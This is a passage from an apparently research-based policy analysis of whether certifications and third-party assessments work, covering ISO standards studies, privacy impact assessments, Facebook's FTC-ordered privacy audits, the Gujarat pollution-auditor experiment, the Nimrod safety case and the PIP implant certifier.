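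A buyer who wanted a cleaner supplier would therefore have learned little from the certificate alone, and more from finding out whether anyone maintained the system after the assessor left. But these results do not prove that good implementation made the facilities cleaner. A plant with a competent manager and modern equipment may both maintain its management system and pollute less, and would perhaps do so without ISO 14001. The lack of a significant difference for the low-quality group also doesn't prove that certification had no effect on them, since noisy data can hide a modest benefit.

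A company that behaved like Boiral's crammers in its first year might be using the system properly by its fourth. Danylak and colleagues found that organisations often sought certification because of outside pressure and came to value it for internal improvements only after several rounds of maintenance, "after the penny dropped", as someone at a certification body put it. Each audit gave the team feedback, and each change to the product forced it to look at the documents again.

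This is encouraging, but the researchers suspected that the providers they interviewed were a favourable selection. They mostly gave positive accounts, while the auditors' reports were more mixed. Most interviewees were managers and security specialists, who have more reason to like the system than a programmer filling in its forms. Companies that gave up their certificates in frustration would also be easy to miss. To find out whether most companies improve or the bored ones just leave, a study could follow a group of them, including those that quit, from their first gap analysis through two recertifications.

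### Do better companies seek certificates?

Suppose certified factories have 4 injuries a year for every 100 workers and uncertified ones have 6. Certification may have prevented two injuries, or safer factories may have been more likely to apply, which researchers call selection. The simplest way to begin separating the two is to look at the same factories before anyone had a certificate:

estimated effect = (C₁ − C₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

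C is the injury rate at the factories that became certified and U is the rate at the others, with 0 for before and 1 for after. If the rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 at the certified factories and from 6.2 to 6.0 at the others, the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of 0.3. The remaining 1.7 of the final 2.0 gap between the two groups existed before certification. The 0.3 may still overstate the effect if the certified factories bought safer machines in the same year for an unrelated reason.

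Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They found that establishments with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified, and that injuries fell further after certification. If both findings hold, the standard does reduce injuries, but a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would exaggerate the effect.

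Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied ISO 9001 among nearly 1,000 companies in California. They matched each adopter with non-adopters that had a similar estimated likelihood of adopting the standard. The online appendix shows that this estimate took into account the cost of a company's injuries in the previous two years. Adoption occurred in only about six of every thousand yearly observations, so there were plenty of non-adopters to choose from.

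The adopters were far less likely to go out of business than the matched companies. Among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average annual earnings. These results are only weak evidence that people used the quality system. If large customers buy only from certified suppliers, a company can win orders with a certificate it got by preparing hastily for the audit. It may also have applied because it expected a big order. Matching on past records cannot remove that kind of selection, because the order was not yet in the records.

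Levine and Toffel seem to have grown more careful about implying causation. In their August 2008 working paper, they said they were examining the standard's "effects" on employees. In the abstract of the 2010 article, they wrote instead about how outcomes "change when employers adopt ISO 9001", though they kept "Affects" in the title.

The safety results in *Quality Management and Job Quality* were much weaker than the results for growth. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Perhaps the companies prevented some minor injuries but no serious accidents. Injury costs also vary widely. In Levine and Toffel's matching data, the average company's costs were about $8,000 a year, while the highest figure was nearly $28 million, so a few terrible accidents could hide a small improvement everywhere else. Since ISO 9001 is a quality standard, a large drop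 in injuries would have been surprising.

Studies of ISO 14001 measure outcomes closer to what the standard is meant to achieve. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that American facilities that joined ISO 14001 complied better with government environmental regulations. Customers' preference for certificates could explain growth in sales, but it cannot easily explain better compliance with the law. Facilities with good compliance records may still be the most willing to invite an auditor in, so the result depends on how well the researchers corrected for differences between facilities that chose to join and those that did not.

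Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases from American manufacturers of transportation equipment. To account for selection, they used an instrumental variable, which makes a factory more likely to get certified but should not otherwise affect its pollution. They also estimated the effect separately for factories with low, medium and high releases. Certification reduced on-site releases at the top 10 percent of emitters. It did not reduce off-site releases, and the researchers warned against expecting a uniform effect.

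The heaviest polluters may simply have had more cheap improvements left to make than other firms. In the published version of the study, Nemati and colleagues (2019) suggested that governments might encourage large firms to adopt ISO 14001. That goes somewhat beyond the finding about heavy polluters, because a large assembly plant may release less pollution than a small metal-plating workshop.

Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi found more positive results in a wider international study. They analysed 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 and found that adopting ISO 14001 reduced carbon emission intensity and increased profitability. Intensity usually means emissions relative to sales or output, so a growing company can reduce its intensity while emitting more carbon overall. Profitability rose more in countries where people cared more about the environment, so some of the gain may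 have come from customers who liked the certificate.

### One certificate for different practices

An average benefit can exist alongside a great deal of box-ticking. Suppose 100 paint factories have the same certificate. Forty use the system every day and reduce solvent spills by 20 percent. The other sixty only update their binders each November, and their spills don't fall. If all the factories started with the same number of spills, the average reduction is 8 percent, although no factory achieved that figure. A large statistical study could detect this benefit, while an interviewer who happened to visit five of the sixty would accurately report finding only box-ticking.

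The figures of forty and sixty are invented, and none of these studies establishes the real proportions. But such a mixture would help explain the mixed findings that Danylak and colleagues report in research on the results of certification. The findings depend on how many serious users a sample contains and on whether researchers measure sales, injuries or pollution.

A buyer and a government also need different things from the evidence. If safer companies are more likely to apply, the certificate helps a buyer find a safe supplier even if it changes nothing inside the companies. A government considering making the certificate compulsory needs to know whether it makes companies safer, because if every company had to apply, the certificate would no longer distinguish the careful ones. Many of the new applicants would be companies that had seen no reason to volunteer. They would be applying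 under outside pressure, the motive that earlier research reviewed by Danylak and colleagues associates with superficial use.

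## Privacy impact assessments and certified privacy programmes

A privacy impact assessment describes a system that has not been built yet. Its writer has to predict what personal information the system will hold, who might misuse it and how badly people could be hurt. A reviewer has little to check except those predictions, whereas an ISO assessor can inspect a factory that is already running. If the writer calls misuse "unlikely" and an employee later sells the database, the statement may still have been reasonable when it was made.

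### The words the two laws leave open

The American duty comes from section 208 of the E-Government Act. An agency must state what personal information a new system will collect, why, how the agency will use, share and secure it, and what choice people will have. Someone who knows the project could answer most of this on one page. Deciding how far to explore the risks is harder. The act requires an assessment "commensurate with" the size of the system, the sensitivity of the information and the risk of harm from its release, so an agency that believes its system is harmless can write very little, even though a longer assessment might show that the belief is wrong.

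Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment for plans "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. It gives three examples, including large-scale monitoring of public places, but does not define "high risk". The assessment must describe the plan, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list measures against them. The organisation has to ask the people affected for their views only "where appropriate". In 2017, European regulators made the threshold easier to apply by publishing nine warning signs, such as sensitive data or vulnerable people, and advising that a project with two of them will usually need an assessment.

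Templates can also reduce the assessment itself to box-ticking. In the British regulator's template, the author rates the likelihood of each harm as remote, possible or probable, its severity as minimal, significant or severe, and the overall risk as low, medium or high. Suppose a bus company plans to store every passenger's journeys for five years. Its project manager writes that an employee could look up where a former girlfriend travels. He rates this "possible" and "significant", takes the overall risk to be "medium", then adds staff passwords as a safeguard and lowers the risk to "low". He has filled in every box without asking why the company needs five years of journeys, how many employees will have a password or whether anyone will review their searches.

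The template may still have done some good, since without it he might never have thought about the former girlfriend. But he has a reason to avoid the word "high". If he still rates the risk as high after the safeguards, the company has to wait for the regulator, which can normally take up to 14 weeks to reply.

Even courts can disagree about whether an assessment is good enough. South Wales Police wrote one for its facial recognition cameras under British policing rules that use the same "high risk" test. The High Court accepted it in 2019. A year later the Court of Appeal found the same document deficient, because the police had assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life.

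### The electronic passport and the border programme

In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) asked why American agencies followed the E-Government Act so inconsistently. They compared the State Department's electronic passport with US-VISIT, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) programme that recorded when foreign visitors entered and left the country. Both agencies planned to use radio-readable chips, so a stranger with the right equipment might be able to track a traveller or read their details from a distance.

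The State Department's assessment barely dealt with such dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, called it "woefully inadequate" in testimony to the Senate. According to CDT (2008), most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while those at DHS were 25 to 35. The group had complained to the Secretary of State in May 2007 and never received a reply. Length is a crude measure, because descriptions of the software can pad an assessment to 30 pages, but one page is probably too short to deal properly with a passport that broadcasts data.

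The chief privacy officer at DHS ordered an assessment of US-VISIT and published it in January 2004, as the programme began. The assessment kept up with the system, at least on paper. DHS says it updated the assessment that September, when it extended the programme to more travellers and to the 50 busiest land crossings and changed how it shared information with law enforcement.

Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the explanation in the agencies themselves. DHS had privacy specialists and a privacy office with unusual standing. The chairman of a House Judiciary subcommittee pointed out at a hearing that it was the first privacy office Congress had created by statute in any federal agency. Its head had to report to Congress every year, and an outside advisory committee reviewed the department's plans. The State Department had no equivalent, and its privacy staff had much less power to hold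 up a project.

A comparison of two agencies cannot show which of these differences mattered most. DHS was also a new department that many people suspected of building a surveillance system, so it had more reason to reassure them. But the later history of the passport suggests that outside scrutiny can work even where the assessment fails. When the State Department asked for public comments in 2005, it received 2,335 and counted 98.5 percent as negative. It then added shielding to the cover and a lock that prevents the chip from being read until an inspector scans the printed page. An expert with some authority could have asked for both before the department published its plan.

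Passport files were vulnerable to insiders too. In March 2008 the State Department admitted that its contractors' employees had looked at the files of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and John McCain, all then running for president. Nextgov's *No Hearings on Privacy Assessments?* (2008) reported that Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology linked the breaches to agencies' lax assessments. A careful assessment would have covered who could open a file and why, but somebody would still have had to enforce those limits.

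### Twenty years of federal assessments

By 2022 agencies had most of the documents in place. GAO's *Privacy* (2022) reviewed 24 agencies and found that they had generally established policies for conducting impact assessments. All 24 had named a senior official for privacy, as the law requires. But those officials often had many other duties and generally delegated much of the privacy work to less senior staff, roughly the arrangement that had failed at the State Department.

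GAO's other findings were worse. Fewer than half the agencies had a framework for managing privacy risk, and ten had not properly set up a strategy for continuous monitoring, according to *GAO Report* (2022) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group whose senior counsel was among the experts GAO consulted. Half the agencies said they did not always know which of their systems held personal information, CyberScoop reported, so they could not know when they had to do an assessment. Many assessments began long after the system went into use.

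A late assessment may satisfy the rule on paper, but it is less likely to change the system. Before an agency buys a system, it can decide not to collect people's birthplaces. Two years later, once the agency has signed the contract, loaded ten million birthplaces and trained its staff, the assessor will be under pressure to conclude that the existing safeguards are enough.

GAO's *Cybersecurity High-Risk Series* (2023) reports that 62 of the review's 64 recommendations to agencies and the White House budget office were still open in February 2023, though five months after the review was too soon to conclude much. In January 2024 the budget office asked the public how to make impact assessments better at reducing risks, including those that AI makes worse, as EPIC (2024) noted in its reply. GAO had examined policies and asked officials about their problems, but it did not test whether agencies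 with better assessments lost or misused less personal information.

Evidence on European assessments is harder to collect. American agencies must publish theirs where practicable, but the GDPR has no such rule, so a researcher generally has to ask each organisation for a copy. The organisations that agree probably have better assessments than those that refuse. A fair test would need a regulator to demand assessments from a random sample of organisations and then check, a year or two later, which harms the organisations had missed.

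### Inside technology companies

Ari Waldman, an American law professor and sociologist, studied how companies turn privacy duties into forms. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products, and watched the sellers demonstrate their products. He concluded that training sessions, audits and paper trails had taken the place of actual protection, much as Edelman had argued about employers' grievance procedures.

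Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation. According to a review in Jotwell, there were 125 interviews, and Waldman set out to explain why companies with well-meaning and well-trained privacy staff still treat people's privacy badly. He argues that companies restrict what these employees can influence and use their work for the companies' own purposes.

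At the bus company, a privacy specialist might first hear of the journey database two weeks before its launch. She can still ask for a clearer notice and stronger passwords, but she can't ask the company to delete journeys after a month, because the sales department has already promised an advertiser five years of data. She does her job conscientiously and signs the review, and everyone else then treats the database as approved.

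Waldman also blamed the design of the law. The GDPR relies heavily on processes such as impact assessments and record-keeping, and he told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that technology companies excel at "neutering process into check-box compliance". Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer, disagreed in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), calling it "a false conclusion" to say that assessments were not working.

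Gidari has a point, because an assessment that persuades a company to drop a bad idea leaves almost nothing for an outsider to see. Waldman could observe how people worked and what they thought of it, but interviews cannot show how often assessments changed a product or how much data would have leaked without them. His interviewees were not a random sample, and as with Boiral's interviews about ISO certificates, the people who resented the paperwork may have been the most eager to talk. The fieldwork is good evidence of how a sincere privacy programme can lose its effect, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

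Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), reached more hopeful conclusions from interviews with privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. Some officers, especially in the United States and Germany, had access to top managers and a say in product design. Where the law concentrated on filings and formalities, officers tended to spend their time on those. American law bans "unfair or deceptive" practices without saying what a company must file. Bamberger and Mulligan thought this vagueness had helped privacy officers, because companies needed someone who could anticipate objections from regulators and customers.

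That is nearly the reverse of what happened to "effective" under Sarbanes-Oxley, perhaps because no auditor had to sign off on "unfair", so nobody needed a checklist to audit against. The two studies also interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and a leading officer asked about her influence is unlikely to say she has none. Waldman also interviewed engineers, who are better placed to know whether privacy officers' advice reached the product. Both accounts could be accurate for the companies they describe.

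### Facebook's first privacy programme

Facebook went through a vague privacy order, favourable outside assessments, a scandal and then a personal certification by its chief executive. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Facebook of letting outside developers see information that users had shared only with a limited audience. Facebook settled by accepting an order that required a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, with controls "appropriate" to its size and the sensitivity of the information. The order also required an outside assessor to report on the programme every two years for 20 years.

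The FTC expected a lot from these reports. In 2012 it told one organisation that the assessor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had "adequately protected" users' privacy. James Kohm, who ran its enforcement division, said the agency did not want an auditor who would rubber-stamp the company's procedures.

Facebook hired PwC, which gave it a favourable opinion in 2013, 2015 and 2017. The last report covered February 2015 to February 2017 and found the controls "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of privacy, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook's data practices were A-OK*. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users from a researcher's personality quiz. EPIC (2018) puts the number at 87 million. Only a few hundred thousand people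 had installed the quiz, but it could also collect their friends' information.

Facebook had known of the misuse since late 2015, well within the period that PwC's last report covered. It had asked the researcher and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said they provided the certifications. 9to5Mac later reported that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the misuse. If Facebook had, PwC presumably decided that the incident did not affect its opinion; otherwise, PwC had less information than Facebook's own lawyers.

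PwC's opinion may have been correct in a narrow sense. Facebook's rules at the time allowed apps to collect information about users' friends, and the researcher broke them by passing that information on. A control that made every developer accept the rules could have worked perfectly while the data of 87 million people left Facebook. To catch this, an assessor would have had to ask whether the rules themselves protected anyone, and it isn't obvious that PwC's assignment included that question.

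Facebook gave makers of phones and other devices special access to its data after a certification process. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* found that PwC's first report to the FTC, in 2013, included a caveat that Facebook had shown PwC little evidence of checking what the manufacturers asserted. PwC's overall opinion was still favourable.

### Gray's critique

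A few weeks after the scandal broke, Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, explained much of this in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray 2018). She examined the published assessments of Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order. Both companies had chosen a type of audit in which management makes assertions about its programme and the assessor gives an opinion on them. The reasoning can become circular, with the assessor certifying that the programme is reasonable because management asserts that it is.

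The companies also chose the criteria. The accounting profession had published detailed privacy principles that an assessor could have used, but PwC wrote that Facebook's management had developed "company-specific criteria" for the programme. Gray quoted a security expert who compared such certification to a high jump in which the athlete builds the bar and sets its height. She also borrowed an example in which an assessor confirms that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor tests whether the system will accept a weak one.

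Much of what Gray found missing would have mattered to the users whose data went to Cambridge Analytica. Gray saw no sign in the published versions of the assessments that anyone had mapped where personal information went after Facebook collected it, or compared the company's practices with its public promises. Such a map would have had to show users' data reaching a quiz developer through their friends.

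Gray's charge of circularity needs some qualification. An auditor can start from management's assertions and then test them hard, as audits of financial controls are supposed to do. PwC's 2013 report devotes more than 50 of its 79 pages to Facebook's controls and PwC's tests of them, so PwC did not simply take the company's word. Gray herself thought a sufficiently detailed assessment of this type would closely resemble an audit. She worked from heavily redacted copies and presented her paper as a draft. Her point about the criteria is stronger, because more testing would not have helped if Facebook's list left out the question that mattered.

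PwC's next report, in 2019, was much harsher. It found that Facebook had not properly authorised developers who built products on its platform and lacked an appropriate procedure for privacy incidents, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC's harsher findings are more likely due to its now knowing where to look than to a decline in Facebook's controls since 2017. In this it resembled the auditors who withdrew their approval of a client's financial controls once its accounts had turned out to be wrong.

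### Zuckerberg's certificates

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much more detailed order, which took effect in April 2020. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, which makes writing impact assessments a permanent duty. If a product poses a material risk, Facebook must also record any safeguard it knew of but did not adopt, and why. Under the same rule, the bus company's project manager would have to write that the company could delete journeys after a month but had decided not to because of the advertiser.

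Several clauses address Gray's complaints. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions. It must look for gaps and weaknesses, identify the evidence for each finding and explain why that evidence is enough. If Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the information of 500 or more users, it must report this to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, so future assessors should learn of such incidents from Facebook rather than from a newspaper.

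The order also requires Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies "in all material respects" and that the company has corrected or disclosed every material failure it knows of. They must also certify compliance with the whole order once a year. In a statement on the settlement, the majority of FTC commissioners stressed that false certifications could expose Zuckerberg and the officers to personal civil and criminal penalties (FTC 2019).

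A chief executive who signs under Sarbanes-Oxley has to judge how much evidence will protect him, but the order specifies this for Zuckerberg. It entitles him to rely "solely" on his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff, summaries of the company's privacy reviews and programme documents, and material issues from the incident reports. This is sensible up to a point, since nobody could read every review at a company that changes its products daily. But it also gives him a defence if a manager leaves a serious problem out of her sub-certification and nobody else reports it, because he can then sign a false statement in good faith.

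The evidence about the new programme comes mainly from its first assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, which reported in July 2021 on the first six months. In a covering letter, Facebook (2021) wrote that the report, which ran to more than 230 pages, had found the programme appropriately comprehensive and its key foundations in place. Two years later, the FTC quoted the same report's finding that "substantial additional work" was necessary. In its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023, the FTC argued that the gaps posed substantial risks to the public and proposed to stop the company, by then called Meta, from launching anything new until an assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained.

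Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that the report had covered only the beginning of a 20-year order and that the company had since assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its systems. Outsiders cannot tell who was right because the published version conceals most of the findings, as Swift (2021) concluded in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* after obtaining extra sections. Still, Protiviti, which had been told to look for weaknesses, found and reported many, whereas PwC had given three favourable opinions in a row under the older, vaguer order. The change of instructions may explain the difference, although Protiviti was also a different firm assessing a new programme.

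None of this is evidence about the personal certificates, because Zuckerberg did not yet have to sign one. The duty began with the first full quarter after the order's first anniversary, so the first certificate was due by mid-November 2021. Protiviti's report covered a period that ended in April. The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users about a messaging app for children and about developers' access to data, but by its own account the errors in the app ended in 2019 and the misleading claims about developers were made between 2018 and June 2020. The *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, which EPIC joined, called the 2020 order ineffective, but its main evidence was Protiviti's report.

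By January 2025 the FTC had issued a decision on its power to modify the order, according to its case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025). The certificates go to the FTC and the Justice Department, not the public, and there is little published evidence of what they changed. Meta spent heavily on privacy after 2019, but it also faced a record fine, a new board committee, a new assessor and the prospect of further penalties.

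The FTC could find out more by asking Meta for the lists of privacy decisions it must compile every quarter, which include whether it approved a product, required changes or rejected it. The lists should cover about a year before the first certificate was due. The certificates may have made a difference if Meta began to reject or change more products once Zuckerberg had to sign, but probably did not if only the number of sub-certifications grew.

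## Assessors chosen and paid by the firms they assess

Facebook hired the firm that assessed its privacy programme, just as paint factories hire their certification bodies and public companies hire their auditors. An assessor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient under any requirement, but leniency is much safer for the assessor when the requirement is vague.

Suppose a relief valve that must open by 55 psi opens at 58. An inspector who wants to please the owner has to record a false number, which anyone with a test bench can expose. An assessor who wants to please the finance director only has to choose the more generous of two readings of "effective", each held by competent people. If a fraud later comes to light, he can say he used his professional judgement, and he may well believe it.

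The finance director benefits too. Imagine that she can sound out several assessors before she hires one, and that each might or might not take a generous enough view of "effective" to pass her controls:

chance of finding a lenient assessor = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that any one assessor would pass the controls, and n is the number of assessors she approaches. If p is 30 percent and she approaches four, she has a 76 percent chance of finding one who will pass them, without anyone lying or taking a bribe. For the faulty valve, p is zero among honest inspectors, so she would need a dishonest one however many she approached.

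The formula assumes that assessors form their views independently and reveal them in advance, which is only partly realistic. But consultants tend to know who is strict, and if strict assessors lose clients, p rises over time. Reputation lowers p only if the people who rely on certificates can tell which assessors are lenient. That is hard under a vague standard, because several years without an accident don't show whether the assessor was strict or lenient.

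### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how being paid by the client affects an assessor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories, most of them textile plants, that had to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution three times a year.

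Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator barely reviewed the reports, because it didn't believe them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

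The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced and measured a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
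4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors, who did not know that anyone would check them.

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

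A plant that knows when the auditor is coming can run its filters properly that day, which could explain part of the gap. It would not explain why the colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors reported. A plant at 40 milligrams gains little from a report that puts it at 140, so its auditor probably did not measure the smoke and wrote down a number that nobody would question.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some cheating continued, since 39 percent of their smoke-particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

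About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for pollution many times over the limit. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

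The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. They doubted that a higher fee alone would have changed much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money. They tentatively estimated that the arrangement cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in its 2015 guidelines.

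Every limit in the experiment was a number, so the results show that bad incentives can corrupt reporting even under a precise standard, but not whether a vague standard would have made the reports worse. Some of the remedies would be harder to apply to a vague standard. The colleges could expose a false reading of 140 because the smoke had a true reading to compare it with. If one auditor calls payment controls "effective" and another disagrees, the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and a bonus for agreement would reward auditors for guessing each other's opinions. Random assignment and payment from a pool should be easier to apply, since neither requires anyone to know the right answer.

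To isolate the effect of vagueness, a researcher could ask auditors to report a pollution reading for every plant and judge whether its controls are "adequate". Only half the plants would choose their own auditor. If choosing the auditor improved the judgments much more than the readings, vagueness would be making the conflict of interest worse.

### Which auditors report more violations

Factory audits for clothing brands and other global buyers cover both precise and vague requirements. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

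Audit teams also reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. Short and colleagues had expected returning auditors to look for the problems they already knew and to grow friendly with the managers. Experience teaches auditors practical tricks, such as how to detect child labour on a day when no children are at work. So an auditor can miss violations without being corrupt, and paying auditors differently would not fix that.

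Fewer reported violations could also mean there were fewer to find. Suppliers who volunteer to pay for an audit may run better factories, or buyers may pay when they already suspect trouble. Nobody re-inspected these factories the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the Gujarat study, but it covers far more countries and kinds of auditor.

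The finding about returning auditors also complicates the case for long assignments. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments might need to last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. But an auditor who knows a factory well enough to find hidden problems may also be too friendly with its manager to report them. One possible compromise is to keep one member of the team and replace the others.

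An auditor may not notice a violation even when the requirement is clear. Checking whether an emergency exit is locked, for example, takes a few seconds and no judgement. Yet Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting SA8000, a standard for working conditions, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some could not escape because emergency exits were locked and windows were barred.

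### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that one of the main failures was in the aircraft's safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

British military rules made safety cases compulsory in September 2002. According to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, drew up the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

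The work should have identified that fuel could leak close to a duct carrying very hot air, which was a serious design flaw. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had presented its part of the work as complete in 2004, although it had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". For many of them it had recommended little more than further work. The ministry's team then rated the risk of fire from the hot duct as "tolerable". In November 2004 the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have served as a warning.

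QinetiQ was supposed to catch such mistakes. Haddon-Cave found that the firm had never clarified its role, had sent someone poorly briefed to the meeting where the ministry accepted BAE's work, and had later signed the work off when it should not have. He called the safety case as a whole "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The ministry, not BAE, had hired QinetiQ, so QinetiQ was independent of the manufacturer. But the ministry's team was writing part of the safety case itself and wanted it finished. Having the customer choose the assessor does little good if the customer, too, wants the safety case signed off.

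BAE left many hazards unassessed, and QinetiQ didn't object. Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the passage quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009). People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the analysis as a "tickbox" exercise. Commercial pressure also played a part, since BAE wanted the ministry to accept the work as finished. A more precise definition of "tolerable" might have made the team's rating harder to defend, but most of the harm came from the missing analysis, which the word's vagueness doesn't explain.

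BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if that is true of the fire, it doesn't excuse the documented failure to assess hazards. The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. He also wanted the people responsible for the equipment to write shorter "risk cases" themselves, to avoid what Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes as a culture of "paper safety".

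### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants around the world until 2010, when investigators found that it had filled them with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade gel. Some ruptured or leaked. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, whose approval of PIP's quality system allowed it to sell the implants in the European Union.

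TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It did not test the implants or examine PIP's purchasing records. TÜV maintained that its job had been to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). It also called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). PIP did work hard to deceive TÜV, and its founder told the police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth.

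A certifier could have noticed the fraud in PIP's accounts. In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have spotted "the obvious discrepancy" between the gel that PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). If a factory buys enough approved gel for 10,000 implants but ships 50,000, an assessor can see from the invoices that something is wrong. The court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women.

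The certifier's duty was vague, and the courts took years to settle what it meant. A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices, examine business records or arrive unannounced, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reported that France's Court of Cassation overturned the 2015 ruling because the certifier had "an obligation of vigilance".

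That court ruled on the question again in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's summary in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites both decisions, so they appear to be the current position in France.

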